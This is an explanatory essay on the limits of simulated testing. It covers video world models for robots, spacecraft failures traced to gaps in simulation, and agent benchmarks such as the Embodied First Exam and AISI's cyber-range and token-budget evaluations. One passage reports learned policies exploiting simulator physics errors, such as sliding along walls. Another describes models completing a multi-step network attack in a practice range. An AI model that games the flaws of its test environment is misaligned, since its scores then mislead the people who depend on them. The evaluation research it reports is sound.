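Waymo (2026) simulates driving for its driverless cars with the Waymo World Model, which is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. Waymo adapted Genie 3 to produce laser-sensor readings as well as camera images. Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the other road users, or change the car's route in a recorded drive. Older methods that reconstruct a recorded drive produce visual errors when the new route differs too much from the original. The published examples include a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, an elephant, and light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge.

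Simulated snow matters because the cities in Waymo's comparison with human drivers get little real snow. A generated snowy street can test whether the driving software recognises the lane and slows down. Stopping in time also depends on tyre grip, which Waymo's announcement doesn't mention. The announcement also gives no figures for how well generated drives match real ones. Waymo could use its own recordings to measure this for ordinary traffic, but it could hardly do so for a tornado.

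### Agreement with a real-robot ranking

Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) report the strongest later result in *RoboWorld*. They took starting photographs from RoboArena, the real-robot testing network, and ran eight of the policies tested there in a video model. GPT-4o scored each of the 4,186 generated 30-second runs from 0 to 5. The policies' average scores correlated at 0.989 with RoboArena's real-robot leaderboard.

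*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a similar correlation, 0.983, from 540 evaluations of six policies. That test was easier in one respect because the policies didn't have to react to generated images. The video model received each policy's sequence of actions along with the first image.

The *RoboWorld* test took about 100 hours on an H100 GPU, including the computing for the policies. That is 86 seconds per run, or nearly three seconds of computing for each second of video. At this rate, 10,000 runs would take one GPU about ten days, hardly faster than the automated real-robot station described earlier. But a company can rent a hundred GPUs to do the runs in parallel, and a bad policy can't damage them as it could a robot.

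Jeon and colleagues also edited the photographs to show places where large-scale testing isn't feasible, such as a mine tunnel, a nuclear facility and an underwater station. Scores in these scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with the same RoboArena leaderboard. Because RoboArena's robots worked in ordinary surroundings, the correlation shows only that the policies kept roughly the same order when the background changed. It doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that the method could reliably test robots before they work in places like these. Nobody tested the policies underwater, where objects float and water resists the arm.

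### Errors in generated video

Objects in a video model's output can appear or vanish without cause. In one of the Veo runs, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling a different one. In *RoboWorld*, a robot may pick up the right object, which then disappears before the robot can put it down. A pass-or-fail judge would count this as a policy failure, so GPT-4o gives partial credit for progress before the error. This helps to rank policies, but it doesn't show what the robot would have done next. For a safety claim, the tester should treat the run after the error as invalid.

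Errors also build up, because each stretch of video starts from the one before. Ma and colleagues compared 40-second generated videos with real ones. For one general-purpose video model, the squared pixel error was about five times as large in the last eight seconds as in the first eight. In some models the picture eventually became meaningless. Giving a model a memory of the first frame and of earlier events greatly reduced the error but did not stop it growing.

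Video models, like physics engines, are weak at simulating contact. A video model may show a successful grasp where the real gripper would have missed. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared 240 runs in a physics simulator with predictions from Ctrl-World, an earlier video model. Ctrl-World wrongly predicted success in 26 runs, about a quarter of its predicted successes. Its average predicted success rate was only 5.4 percentage points too high, which implies that it also wrongly predicted failure in 13 runs, offsetting half of the false successes.

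The direction of the bias varies between video models. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that two video models made tasks too easy, and Ma and colleagues saw the same tendency in several competition entries. The Veo simulator underestimated success, as did the pretrained models in *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026). Testers therefore can't apply one standard correction and would need paired real trials for each model and kind of task.

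Automatic quality checks can also mislead. Ma and colleagues point out that a completely still video scores well on background stability, even though it doesn't reflect any of the robot's actions. They also had an AI model rate how realistically the robot and objects interacted. Its ratings correlated slightly negatively with people's scores for how well the video matched the real run, and the researchers concluded that such models can't yet judge physical realism reliably.

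Cameras don't measure force, so most of these systems have no force readings. *Physical Canvas* (2026) describes a world model that combines vision with touch. Extra training on state data raised its average correlation with real success rates from 0.60 to 0.89 across four tasks. This result covers only task success, so it doesn't show that the model can predict the force on a hand.

### Whether the failures match

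A video model can rank policies well and still be wrong about how they fail. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven video models on this, mostly using physics simulators as the reference. In one block-sorting task, a policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of the reference runs and while placing a block in 16%. In one video model, the figures were 6% and 46%, so an engineer relying on it would have tried to improve placing instead of grasping.

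The researchers also looked for small changes to a scene that sharply reduced a policy's success, such as turning a bottle by 20 degrees. They chose 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions where the success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points, then remeasured the reference rates with new runs. The table shows how often the video models correctly predicted which condition had the lower success rate, with predicted ties counted as wrong.

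| What changed | Seven video models | Reference simulator, run again |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 49–69% | 100% |
| Orientation | 26–59% | 95% |
| Size | 29–76% | 100% |

In the bottle example, the reference success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Of the seven video models, four predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. Across all pairs and models, 95% of the predictions understated the change.

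The 95% figure partly reflects Zhang and colleagues' choice to test only pairs where the reference changed sharply. A video model that placed the same drop 20 degrees further on would count as having missed it. The result shows that video models can't be relied on to predict whether a particular bottle position is safe, but not that they are insensitive to scene changes in general. The test of sharp changes also used no real robots. In a separate comparison with a real humanoid robot, the models' estimates of how often each type of failure occurred were off by an average of 9 to 24 percentage points, less than the 16 to 34 in the main simulated test.

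The best model in *WorldFailBench* reached a correlation of only 0.60 for success rates, while a repeat of the reference runs reached 0.94. Jeon and colleagues reported 0.989. The gap may reflect the different video models tested, but the two studies also averaged differently. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang and colleagues calculated a separate correlation for each task. Jeon and colleagues averaged each policy's score over many tasks and rooms, so errors in single scenes can cancel out, and their correlation rose as they added trials. A developer can use such an average to choose between policies, but a safety claim about a particular hazard depends on results in individual scenes.

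### Wider tests or better-looking errors

Video models let testers observe which actions a policy selects in a wider range of situations. Testers can check whether a robot reaches past a hand, picks the wrong bottle or drives towards floodwater without having to build the scene. Video models add much less when the danger depends on force, weight or grip, since a generated floor may look wet without being any more slippery.

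Physics engines also make errors that look normal, as when robots slid along walls in Habitat. But a tester can inspect an engine's equations, or halve the time step and see whether the result changes, and software can detect many of the worst breakdowns. A video model has no comparable time step to shorten, and even a serious error may look smooth, such as a cup rising with a gripper that missed it. Generating the same scene several times shows how much the predictions vary, but they could all be wrong in the same way.

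Developers are working on both problems. *ProWorld* (2026) describes a model trained to reproduce the results of failed actions, so that it doesn't show them as successes. *HaWMPO* (2026) adds a separate program that scores how unreliable each set of eight frames is, much as Alloy grades its simulated worlds. That program learned from generated clips paired with recordings of the real outcomes, so it is probably least dependable in rare scenes that have no recordings.

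For now, video models are more useful for finding possible dangers than for showing that a robot policy is safe. When a generated video shows a robot touching a hand, testers can stage the scene with a dummy to check whether the danger is real, as Google DeepMind did. But if 10,000 generated runs show no injuries, testers can't tell whether the policy is safe or the model rarely generates injuries.

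Another approach generates the surroundings but still simulates the physics. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system combining generated environments with robot simulation fitted to each real task. The company says the system predicts which policies will do better on real robots and where they will fail. The company also acknowledges that the shape, weight and friction of real objects may be uncertain, so someone still has to measure or estimate them.

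## Failures in use that simulation had not covered

Machines that passed simulated tests and then failed in use show what the tests left out. Some of the best-documented cases are spacecraft. Developers cannot rehearse a Mars landing on Mars, so they rely heavily on simulation, and they usually have to explain why an expensive mission failed. The spacecraft described here also controlled themselves at critical moments, using software that turned sensor readings into engine commands.

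### A flight tested in pieces

Boeing built the Starliner capsule to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. On its first flight to orbit, an uncrewed test in December 2019, it separated normally from its Atlas V rocket but missed the engine firing that should have put it into a stable orbit. Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems* explains that a coding error made the capsule copy the time from the rocket's computer hours before launch instead of during the final countdown, so by the capsule's clock the time for the firing had long passed. After a delay caused by radio trouble, ground controllers commanded the firing themselves, but the capsule had used too much fuel to reach the station.

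Boeing had tested the flight software one part of the mission at a time. Its joint simulation with United Launch Alliance, the rocket's maker, ended at the point where the capsule separates from the rocket. The missed firing was due about half an hour after liftoff. John Mulholland, who managed the Starliner program for Boeing, said the joint test would have revealed the error if it had run "for a number of minutes longer".

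A single run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours, about as long as the flight. But a half-hour run would have caught the clock error. Mulholland also said that the team had not recognised how much depended on the clock, which explains the omission better than the length of a full run does. Testing the mission in pieces can hide this kind of error because someone has to supply the starting state for each piece. If testers start the orbital piece with the correct time, it passes, even though the launch piece would have ended with the clock hours wrong.

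While the capsule was in orbit, Boeing and NASA searched the rest of its software and found a more dangerous error. Before re-entry, Starliner discards its service module, the section that holds most of its engines. The module's controller needs one map of thrusters and valves while the module is attached and another after it separates, but Boeing had loaded only the first. With the wrong map, the discarded module could have hit the capsule and damaged its heat shield.

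Boeing had tested this part of the software with an emulator, a program that stands in for a piece of hardware, because the real controller was in New Mexico for engine tests. The emulator didn't have the correct map either, so the test missed the error. Engineers repeated the test during the flight, with the real controller back in the laboratory. They found the fault and sent a correction before re-entry.

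A joint NASA and Boeing review listed 61 actions to address the two software errors, including better end-to-end tests and emulators that match the real system closely enough to reveal faults. The final list, which also covered the radio trouble, had 80 recommendations, 21 of them on testing and simulation (Via Satellite, 2020).

Boeing later showed that a full run was feasible. Space Daily's *Starliner completes full space station mission simulation* (2021) describes a five-day rehearsal of the whole mission, which took several months to prepare. NASA says astronauts took part in a similar rehearsal before the first crewed flight, using the same software from before launch until landing.

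Thrusters nevertheless failed on that crewed flight in 2024, and the capsule temporarily could not move forward to dock. A software rehearsal was unlikely to reveal the problem, which depended on how the thrusters behaved when hot. Boeing's *Starliner thruster ground testing complete, data reviews underway* (2024) says engineers reproduced the loss of thrust on the ground with longer and more frequent pulses, which brought the test closer to flight temperatures.

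NASA had known about these untested conditions for years. According to The Space Review, NASA's later investigation found that tests before the 2019 flight had shown the thrusters might get hotter than they were qualified for. Thrusters also failed on both uncrewed flights, but NASA accepted the risk.

### A parachute that swung harder than its model

The European Space Agency (ESA) sent the Schiaparelli lander to Mars in 2016 to practise for a later mission, but the lander crashed at about 150 metres per second. The inquiry, summarised in *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), traced the crash to violent swinging after the parachute opened and to how the software handled it.

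The lander was swinging back and forth about 2.5 times a second, so its average direction hardly changed. But its rotation sensor could measure only up to a certain rate, and above that limit it raised a warning flag. While the flag was up, the software calculated the lander's direction as if it were turning steadily at the limit. The resulting estimate was wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were almost upside down.

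Engineers believed that the flag on Schiaparelli lasted 15 ms, but it stayed up much longer. If the limit is roughly 150 degrees per second, 15 ms adds about 2 degrees of error, while an error of 165 degrees takes 1.1 seconds to build up. The inquiry concluded that Schiaparelli would probably have landed safely if the flag had lasted 15 ms.

The wrong direction then led to a wrong altitude. The radar measured the distance *d* to the ground along its beam, and the software multiplied it by the cosine of the estimated angle θ between the beam and the vertical:

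$$h = d\cos\theta$$

The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so the software calculated an altitude of about −3.6 km when the true altitude was 3.7 km. It had no check to reject a negative altitude. It detected that the radar and the rotation sensor disagreed, but after five seconds it used the radar data because the lander could not land without them. It then released the parachute as if the ground were near.

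The landing engines switched off after three seconds, as soon as their control logic allowed. The software was programmed to stop them when the lander's energy fell below a threshold. Per kilogram, that energy is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}v^2 + gh$$

where *v* is the speed of descent and *g* is gravity, about 3.7 m/s² on Mars. With *h* at −3.6 km, the lander would have had to fall at more than 160 metres per second for *E* to be positive. It fell freely for the last 34 seconds.

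ESA's contractors had used two simulators. One simulated the whole descent many times under randomly varied conditions, and was the only tool for checking whether the landing would work. The other was a test bench that connected electronics like those on the lander to a simulated descent. The bench had to run in real time with the electronics, so it used simplified models of the air, parachute and thrusters.

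When a parachute opens at twice the speed of sound, its open area grows and shrinks rapidly, so its pull on the lander surges. Neither simulator included this effect, which the inquiry found could by itself explain the excessive rotation. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory simulated the descent with a more detailed parachute model, and in many runs the rotation exceeded the sensor's limit.

A much simpler model of the swinging agreed with NASA's result. For the next mission, the inquiry recommended also testing the software with a simple oscillating force that varies in size and direction, which would take very little computing. The original simulations had shown that rates above 150 degrees per second were possible, but nobody followed this up by combining the worst plausible conditions. More random runs of the same model would not have helped because, as Tolker-Nielsen points out, the results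 are meaningless if the parachute model is wrong.

Engineers could have checked the flag's duration without simulation. Spinning the real rotation sensor beyond its limit and timing the flag would probably have revealed the mistake. On the test bench, they could check the sensor's wiring but could not feed it motion, and nobody tested its behaviour beyond the limit after delivery. ESA had also cancelled a high-altitude parachute drop test, but the inquiry concluded that it would have missed the problem because the parachute would have opened below the speed of sound.

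### A crater rim outside the simulated terrain

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander in April 2023 because the software rejected a correct measurement. As the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, the ground dropped by about 3 km and the altitude reading from its laser rangefinder jumped by the same amount. According to ispace (2023), the software compared each reading with its own estimate and discarded the reading if

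$$|h_{\text{measured}} - h_{\text{estimated}}| > \text{limit}$$

Engineers had added this filter to protect the lander from a faulty sensor. Once the software discarded the rangefinder's data, it could not correct its altitude estimate, which reached zero when the lander was still about 5 km up. The lander kept descending at less than 1 metre per second until its fuel ran out, and then fell. A fall from 5 km in lunar gravity ends at about 127 metres per second, which fits the impact speed of more than 100 metres per second that SpaceNews reported.

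The company had run many landing simulations, but mostly for its original site, Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. It changed the site after the critical design review in February 2021, and the later simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new route. Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, said the company moved the site to get more value from the mission for itself and its paying customers.

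Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, puts the decision one month before the December 2022 launch, while Quartz says "months before". A month may have been too little time for ispace to repeat its tests properly, but leaving them unchanged would have been more clearly a choice if it had a year.

Because the simulations used real terrain data, a single simulated descent over the rim of Atlas should have triggered the filter. Running thousands more descents over the plain would not have exposed the fault. The American company Draper wrote the software, but ispace accepted the blame because the fault came from its own requirements.

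Guarding against a faulty rangefinder was reasonable: ispace (2025) attributed its second lander's crash in June 2025 to an anomaly in the laser rangefinder. *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (SpacePolicyOnline, 2025) reports that the software changes made after the first crash had worked, but that the company had not yet determined exactly what went wrong with the hardware. A better terrain simulation would have addressed only the first crash, although the two looked similar from outside.

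### Policies that exploit errors in the engine

Engineers wrote the rules that failed on these spacecraft. A robot policy that learns in a simulator can also fail by exploiting errors in the simulated physics. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that such a policy can endanger the robot and anyone near it.

In one measured case, navigation policies learned to slide along walls in the Habitat simulator and then got a real robot stuck. Kadian and colleagues could switch sliding off in the simulator's settings, so the error did not come from a shortage of computing.

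The contact shortcuts described earlier are more closely tied to computing limits, because developers use them to keep simulators fast. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that such shortcuts can make grasps unstable, and that a policy could exploit a simulator's wrong assumptions about people. If simulated pedestrians always step aside, a robot might learn that it never needs to slow down. These warnings are plausible, but they don't show how often real robots fail for such reasons.

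### A walking robot and a glass wall

Chua, Scicluna and Paul's 2026 experiment with Boston Dynamics' Spot, described earlier, shows that changing the building and sensors can expose unsafe behaviour. The navigation method had completed 2,000 simulated searches in 20 scanned environments, with room labels suited to homes. The real trials were on a university floor with offices, laboratories and glass walls.

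The researchers ran half the trials from each of two starting points. All seven cases in which the robot entered an off-limits area or tried to walk through glass occurred in trials from the same starting point.

| Starting point | Trials | Found the object | Timed out or chose the wrong object | Entered an off-limits area or tried to walk through glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 33 | 19 | 14 | 0 |
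| P2 | 33 | 11 | 15 | 7 |

A tester who had used only P1 would have seen no safety failures in 33 trials. By the rule of three, that gives an upper bound of about 9% on the failure rate, but the rate from P2 was 21%. The bound would have been correct for P1 but would have misled anyone who assumed it covered the whole floor.

Spot mapped obstacles with a depth camera, which can measure the distance to whatever is behind a pane of glass instead of to the glass. Adding glass walls to the simulated buildings would therefore have revealed the problem only if the simulated camera had the same weakness. The simulated camera also measured distances up to 5 metres, while the real system used a range of 0.3 to 3 metres.

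The real robot ran a slightly different program from the simulated one. Chua and colleagues removed a component that masked floors, walls and ceilings in the camera images because it was too slow to run in real time. They also lowered the confidence threshold for identifying an object, after blurred images in early trials made the robot miss large items such as wheelie bins. The lower threshold may have contributed to the 15 trials in which the robot chose the wrong object, though the researchers did not test this change separately.

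### Which accounts blame computing or test time

Only some of these accounts mention computing or test time, and none presents it as the main cause of the failure.

| Failure | What the tests left out | Main reason given | Computing or test time mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starliner, wrong clock | The minutes after separation | The team did not recognise the clock's importance | Yes, a full run takes over 25 hours |
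| Starliner, thruster map | The real controller | It was in use for another test | No |
| Starliner, loss of thrust | The heat of the real firing pattern | NASA accepted a known risk | No |
| Schiaparelli | Surges in parachute force, an overloaded sensor | Weak modelling, few worst-case checks, poor control of suppliers | Yes, but only for the test bench |
| ispace, first lander | Terrain near the new site | A change of site after the design review | No |
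| Spot | Glass walls, a shorter-range camera | Differences between the simulated and real set-ups | Yes, but only for software on the real robot |

GeekWire reports that engineers divided the Starliner simulation to avoid a run of more than 25 hours, and SpaceNews also gives the length of the tests as the reason. In Space Daily's *Boeing says longer Starliner software tests could have prevented flight failure*, Mulholland says the decision was "definitely not a matter of cost". Both can be true if the team wanted to avoid a long, awkward test and wasn't worried about the expense. However, Mulholland was defending the program's work, and the joint review with NASA also found organisational problems at Boeing.

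A faster computer might not have made the Starliner test much shorter. Real flight computers run at their own speed, so a test that includes them takes as long as the part of the mission it covers. Emulators can run faster, but an inaccurate emulator hid the thruster-map error. Boeing's five-day rehearsal also needed months of preparation to configure equipment, connect communications and supply simulated sensor data.

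Schiaparelli's developers were limited more by money and time than by computing. To save money, they replaced duplicate electronics with a single set. Launch opportunities to Mars come only every 26 months, and the inquiry found that schedule pressure encouraged shortcuts in how the lander detected and recovered from faults. More computing would have allowed a better parachute model on the test bench, but the other simulator left out the same parachute effect even though it didn't have to keep up with real electronics.

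Computing limits may still matter more than these accounts suggest. Teams that have worked with slow simulations for years may split their tests into pieces out of habit, and investigators would blame poor test planning. If a full mission had taken ten minutes to simulate, Boeing's engineers would probably have run it routinely, whether or not anyone suspected a fault in the clock.

### Failures that nobody investigated

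These cases are known only through investigations, so they can't show how often each kind of omission causes failures. Without the crash, the weaknesses in Schiaparelli's parachute model and fault handling would probably have gone unnoticed. Wall reports in *European Mars Lander Crashed Due to Data Glitch, ESA Concludes* that ESA's director general, Jan Woerner, said much the same. A successful landing would have looked like evidence that the simulations were good, and the next mission had inherited much of the same parachute model.

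Engineers found Starliner's thruster-map error before re-entry only because the clock error had prompted them to look for other faults. The inquiry into Schiaparelli's crash also found a sign error in the flight software that had not contributed to the crash. Other spacecraft that landed safely may contain similar errors, but nobody has a comparable reason to look for them.

The available data also limit what investigators can find. Schiaparelli sent some measurements during its descent but stored others to transmit after landing, and those were lost in the crash. A household robot that drops a pan may leave even less evidence, and its owner may not report it. Expensive, public failures with good recordings are therefore easier to study than small, frequent ones.

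Chua and colleagues found a similar gap in earlier studies of object-finding robots. Several tested their methods only in simulation, while others reported successful real trials without analysing the failures. One study reported 70% success in ten real trials but analysed failures in detail only for simulated runs.

Hindsight makes missing tests look more obvious than they were. After a crash, investigators know which half-hour of flight or which crater rim mattered, whereas the original team had to choose among thousands of possible tests. The public record also tends to leave out the faults that simulation caught before launch, because engineers usually fix them and no public inquiry follows.

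## What limits simulated tests of software agents

A software agent that books flights or repairs code has no body, so its testers seldom need a physics engine. They still have to supply everything the agent acts on, including websites, files, other computers and people. Some of these are easy to copy exactly, but others are as hard to simulate as a person pulling their hand away from a robot arm.

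### What takes the place of physics

For some tasks, testers can use real software instead of a simulation. To test whether an agent can fix a bug, for example, they can run the same code a programmer would run. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Lee (2026) gives this as a reason AI has improved so quickly at programming. The rules of a programming language are exact, so skills learned in practice carry over to real work. But most office jobs also involve other people and the wider world, which Lee calls "almost impossible to simulate".

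Testers mainly use four substitutes:

- A copied website is a private version of a shop or an email service, filled with invented products and messages.
- A practice network, also called a cyber range, is a group of computers with deliberate security weaknesses that an agent tries to break into.
- A simulated user is a language model that plays a person, such as a customer who wants a refund but has lost the receipt.
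- Simulated tool replies come from a language model that writes what a bank's or an airline's software would have returned.

Copied websites and practice networks keep a record of their state, as a physics engine does. Suppose an agent transfers $200 from an account that holds $500. A copied bank stores the new balance of $300, which a tester can check afterwards. A language model that writes the bank's replies has to work out the balance from the conversation so far, and it might report $500. Like the video models described earlier, it makes new situations easy to produce, but its output can contain contradictions that look plausible.

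Simulated users are cheap too, but when one model plays thousands of them, they may all behave in similar ways. A real customer might misread a question, give up halfway or paste in someone else's card number. If the model rarely does these things, running more conversations won't show how the agent handles them.

A copied website takes little computing to run. Most of the expense comes from the agent, which reads and writes tokens (short pieces of text) at every step and may work for hours. Testers therefore limit tokens, time and the number of attempts. Building each environment also takes skilled labour.

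### The Embodied First Exam

Tests in which a software agent controls a simulated robot have both these limits and those of simulated physics. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, which are AI models that write and run programs, on 1,156 tasks with 47 robots. The tasks range from untying a knot to playing soccer. An agent can move the robot directly, write a program to control it, or train a policy.

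The researchers built nine of the 35 task groups and adapted the rest from existing benchmarks such as BEHAVIOR-1K. Each adapted group keeps its original simulator, so it also keeps the weaknesses of that simulator's physics engine. The time steps range from 1 ms to about 17 ms.

A task can have up to three settings:

- In the Privileged Setting, the agent can read the exact position of every object and reset the scene as often as it likes. It usually submits a list of movements, which a separate program replays and grades.
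- In the Standard Setting, the agent has only the robot's sensors, and most tasks allow no resets. The simulation pauses while the agent thinks.
- The Realtime Setting is like the Standard one, but the simulation keeps running while the agent thinks.

Wang and colleagues evaluated eight agents on a core set of 456 hard tasks. The table shows the four best in the Standard Setting.

| Model | Standard (456 tests) | Privileged (391 tests) | Realtime (54 tests) |
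|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34% | 77% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25% | 59% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 24% | 43% | 9% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 10% | 38% | 7% |

On the 391 tasks that have both settings, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 77% of the Privileged tests but 30% of the Standard ones. To find out why, the researchers ran each task in its default setting, which is Realtime for some tasks, and gave the model some of the missing help. Its success rate rose from 28% to 45% when it could look up the exact state of objects, to 53% with unlimited resets, and to 68% with both. When it had resets, two-thirds of its successes came in episodes that started from a saved state, which let it retry a difficult stage without repeating the whole task.

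In one simulated task, a robot had to carry three sheets of plywood in from a garden. In the Privileged Setting, Claude Opus 5.5 practised each stage in a copy of the simulator, where it could reset after a fall, and then submitted a successful run. In the Standard Setting, it drove the robot backwards and sideways without checking the cameras, hit a kerb and tipped over. The Privileged score counts the submitted run but not the falls in practice. A real robot can't undo a fall, so this score is weak evidence of how safely the agent would work in someone's garden.

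### Tests without a running clock

Only 86 of the 1,156 tasks have a Realtime test. Wang and colleagues say they limited this setting to tasks with moving objects or opponents "due to compute constraints". Researchers did not give this reason for many of the gaps described earlier.

A Realtime simulator must run at least as fast as real time. By default, the exam runs a task at full speed only if its simulator can run at least three times faster than real time. Otherwise, the exam slows the simulated world, which gives the agent more time to think per simulated second. This makes the test easier than real life in the respect it is supposed to measure.

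Agents solved considerably fewer tasks when the simulation kept running while they decided what to do. On the 54 core tasks with both settings, GPT-6 Astra solved 23 with the simulation paused and 17 with it running (the Realtime setting). Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 10 to 4, and Gemini 4 Argon from 15 to 5. Most household tasks have no Realtime version, so they can't test whether an agent would act quickly enough to stop a pot from boiling over.

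### The exam's safety tasks

One of the new groups, the Embodied Safety Exam, has 72 tasks, 50 of them in the core set. It pairs requests that would cause harm if the robot carried them out literally with harmless requests of the same kind. The agent must refuse the harmful requests and complete the harmless ones. Some hazards are hidden, and others appear only during the task. Whether the agent passes depends on what physically happens in the simulation, so it gets no credit for writing that it will be careful, and an agent that refuses everything fails the harmless requests.

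The published totals imply that GPT-6 Astra, the best agent overall, passed between 22 and 37 of the 50 core safety tests. Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon passed 13 of the tests that GPT-6 Astra failed, more than in any other group of tasks, so it was not reliably the best on safety. An agent could fail a test by causing harm, refusing a harmless request or fumbling an object. The success rate counts all three as failures, although only the first is clearly dangerous.

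None of the core safety tasks has a Privileged version, and at most four of the 72 have a second setting. The exam therefore shows very little about how time pressure affects safety. In the Standard Setting, an agent can think for minutes about a hazard that has just appeared without the hazard getting worse.

The agents did best on ManiGuard, an adapted benchmark whose instructions state the safety rules. Among groups with at least five Standard tests, it was the only one in which the three strongest agents succeeded in 60% or more of their attempts. Knowing the rules may have helped, but ManiGuard has only seven core tasks. In one of them, the robot had to roll a potato from a tray into a box without touching the potato. GPT-6 Astra got it into the box but failed because a finger had brushed it once.

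### What a single attempt can show

Each agent made one attempt per test. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, one attempt without a failure shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 95%. A recorded failure is uncertain too. In one follow-up, Wang and colleagues reran GPT-6 Astra's tests, removing only the interface's announcements of success, and about one in six of the 188 failures they examined became passes.

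An attempt by GPT-6 Astra in the Standard Setting cost $27.10 on average at list prices. One attempt at each of the 456 core tests therefore cost about $12,400, and ten attempts at each would cost about $124,000 for a single agent. Showing that the agent fails a single task less than once in 1,000 attempts would take 3,000 runs without a failure, or about $81,000. All of this money pays for tokens rather than physics simulation. The exam's token limit was high enough that no attempt reached it, but time limits of 30 minutes to four hours cut some attempts short. After three hours of assembling an IKEA piece, GPT-6 Astra still had one bolt to tighten by 3.7 mm.

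Wang and colleagues list several other limitations:

- Results depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. GPT-6 Astra solved 34% of the Standard tests in one harness and 22% in another.
- The core set leaves out tasks that the researchers judged easy or that a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, had solved. Success rates on the full exam would be higher, and the selection may count against GPT-6 Astra, which belongs to the same family.
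- For 392 of the 1,156 tasks, nobody has supplied a reference solution, so some may be impossible in one or more settings.
- Agents may have memorised published solutions to the adapted tasks.

The grading rules also affect the score. If an agent's actions crash the simulator in the Standard Setting, the attempt counts as a failure rather than being dropped. In the Privileged Setting, four groups of tasks run in simulators that don't replay movements exactly. The grader replays those submissions up to three times and accepts them if any replay succeeds, so it may pass a movement that works only one time in three.

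All the exam's scores come from simulation. In a separate demonstration, two agents used a real robot arm to try to guide a metal loop along a bent wire without touching it. GPT-6 Astra completed the wire in two of eight trials and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The researchers say the demonstration does not measure how well the exam predicts results on hardware.

### How a larger token budget changes the result

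Testers usually use extra computing to run the same robot policy more times, but a software agent given more tokens within a run becomes more capable because it can plan further, check its work and recover from mistakes. A claim that an agent cannot do something dangerous therefore holds only for a stated token budget.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured this effect for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They plotted the average score against the number of tokens used:

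$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbb{1}\{\kappa_i \le t\}$$

Here $s_i$ is the best score of attempt *i*, and $\kappa_i$ is the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. If the curve is still rising at the token limit, the final score understates what the agent could do. The table shows the average gain from exceeding testers' usual budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
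|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, software | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench, computer tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath, mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench, medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains differed widely between models. On HealthBench, raising the budget to more than 600 times the usual amount made almost no difference. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and least when it gets little feedback.

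The scores are based on the best of up to 999 submissions, and in half of the main experiment the agent was told whether each submission was correct. An accountant who uses an agent to prepare a tax return gets no such feedback. The results are therefore closer to what an agent can achieve than to what a user would normally get from it.

In tests on practice networks, the token limit can determine whether an agent succeeds. AISI's network "The Last Ones" imitates a company's computers, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack in April 2026, succeeding in three of ten attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. No model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a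 tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have reported no successes.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. A later version of the model succeeded in six of ten attempts, which may be a real improvement or partly luck.

Even a modest success rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. With a success rate of 30%, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one success. This assumes that a failed attack has no consequences, which is true on an undefended practice network but perhaps not on a real one.

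### The cost of runs and the labour of building tasks

A single long run is not very expensive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, on work with the security company Irregular, reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, with a maximum below $60. About 8% of AISI's tasks could be solved only with 10 to 50 million tokens.

The total grows because testers need to run many tasks several times each, and because each doubling of the token budget adds only about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling adds four points, raising the success rate from 50% to 70% takes five doublings, or 32 times as many tokens.

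Yet AISI deliberately keeps a much lower token limit for one of its main measurements, an estimate of the longest cyber task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. For the best models, this length was roughly two hours at 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours at 50 million. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without the low limit, the newest models succeed so often that the length cannot be calculated. In May 2026, only six of the tasks took a human eight hours or more, and the longest took 12.

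AISI has run out of hard tasks, and more computing power can't solve that problem. Someone with years of experience has to design each new task, check that it works and, ideally, time other experts doing it. Practice networks take even more work, and AISI had only two in May 2026. The later version of Mythos Preview completed both.

The low token limit also makes progress look slower, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. AISI found that the recent trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A government that relied on the cheaper 2.5-million-token test would underestimate both what the models can do and how quickly they are improving.

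### Networks that nobody defends

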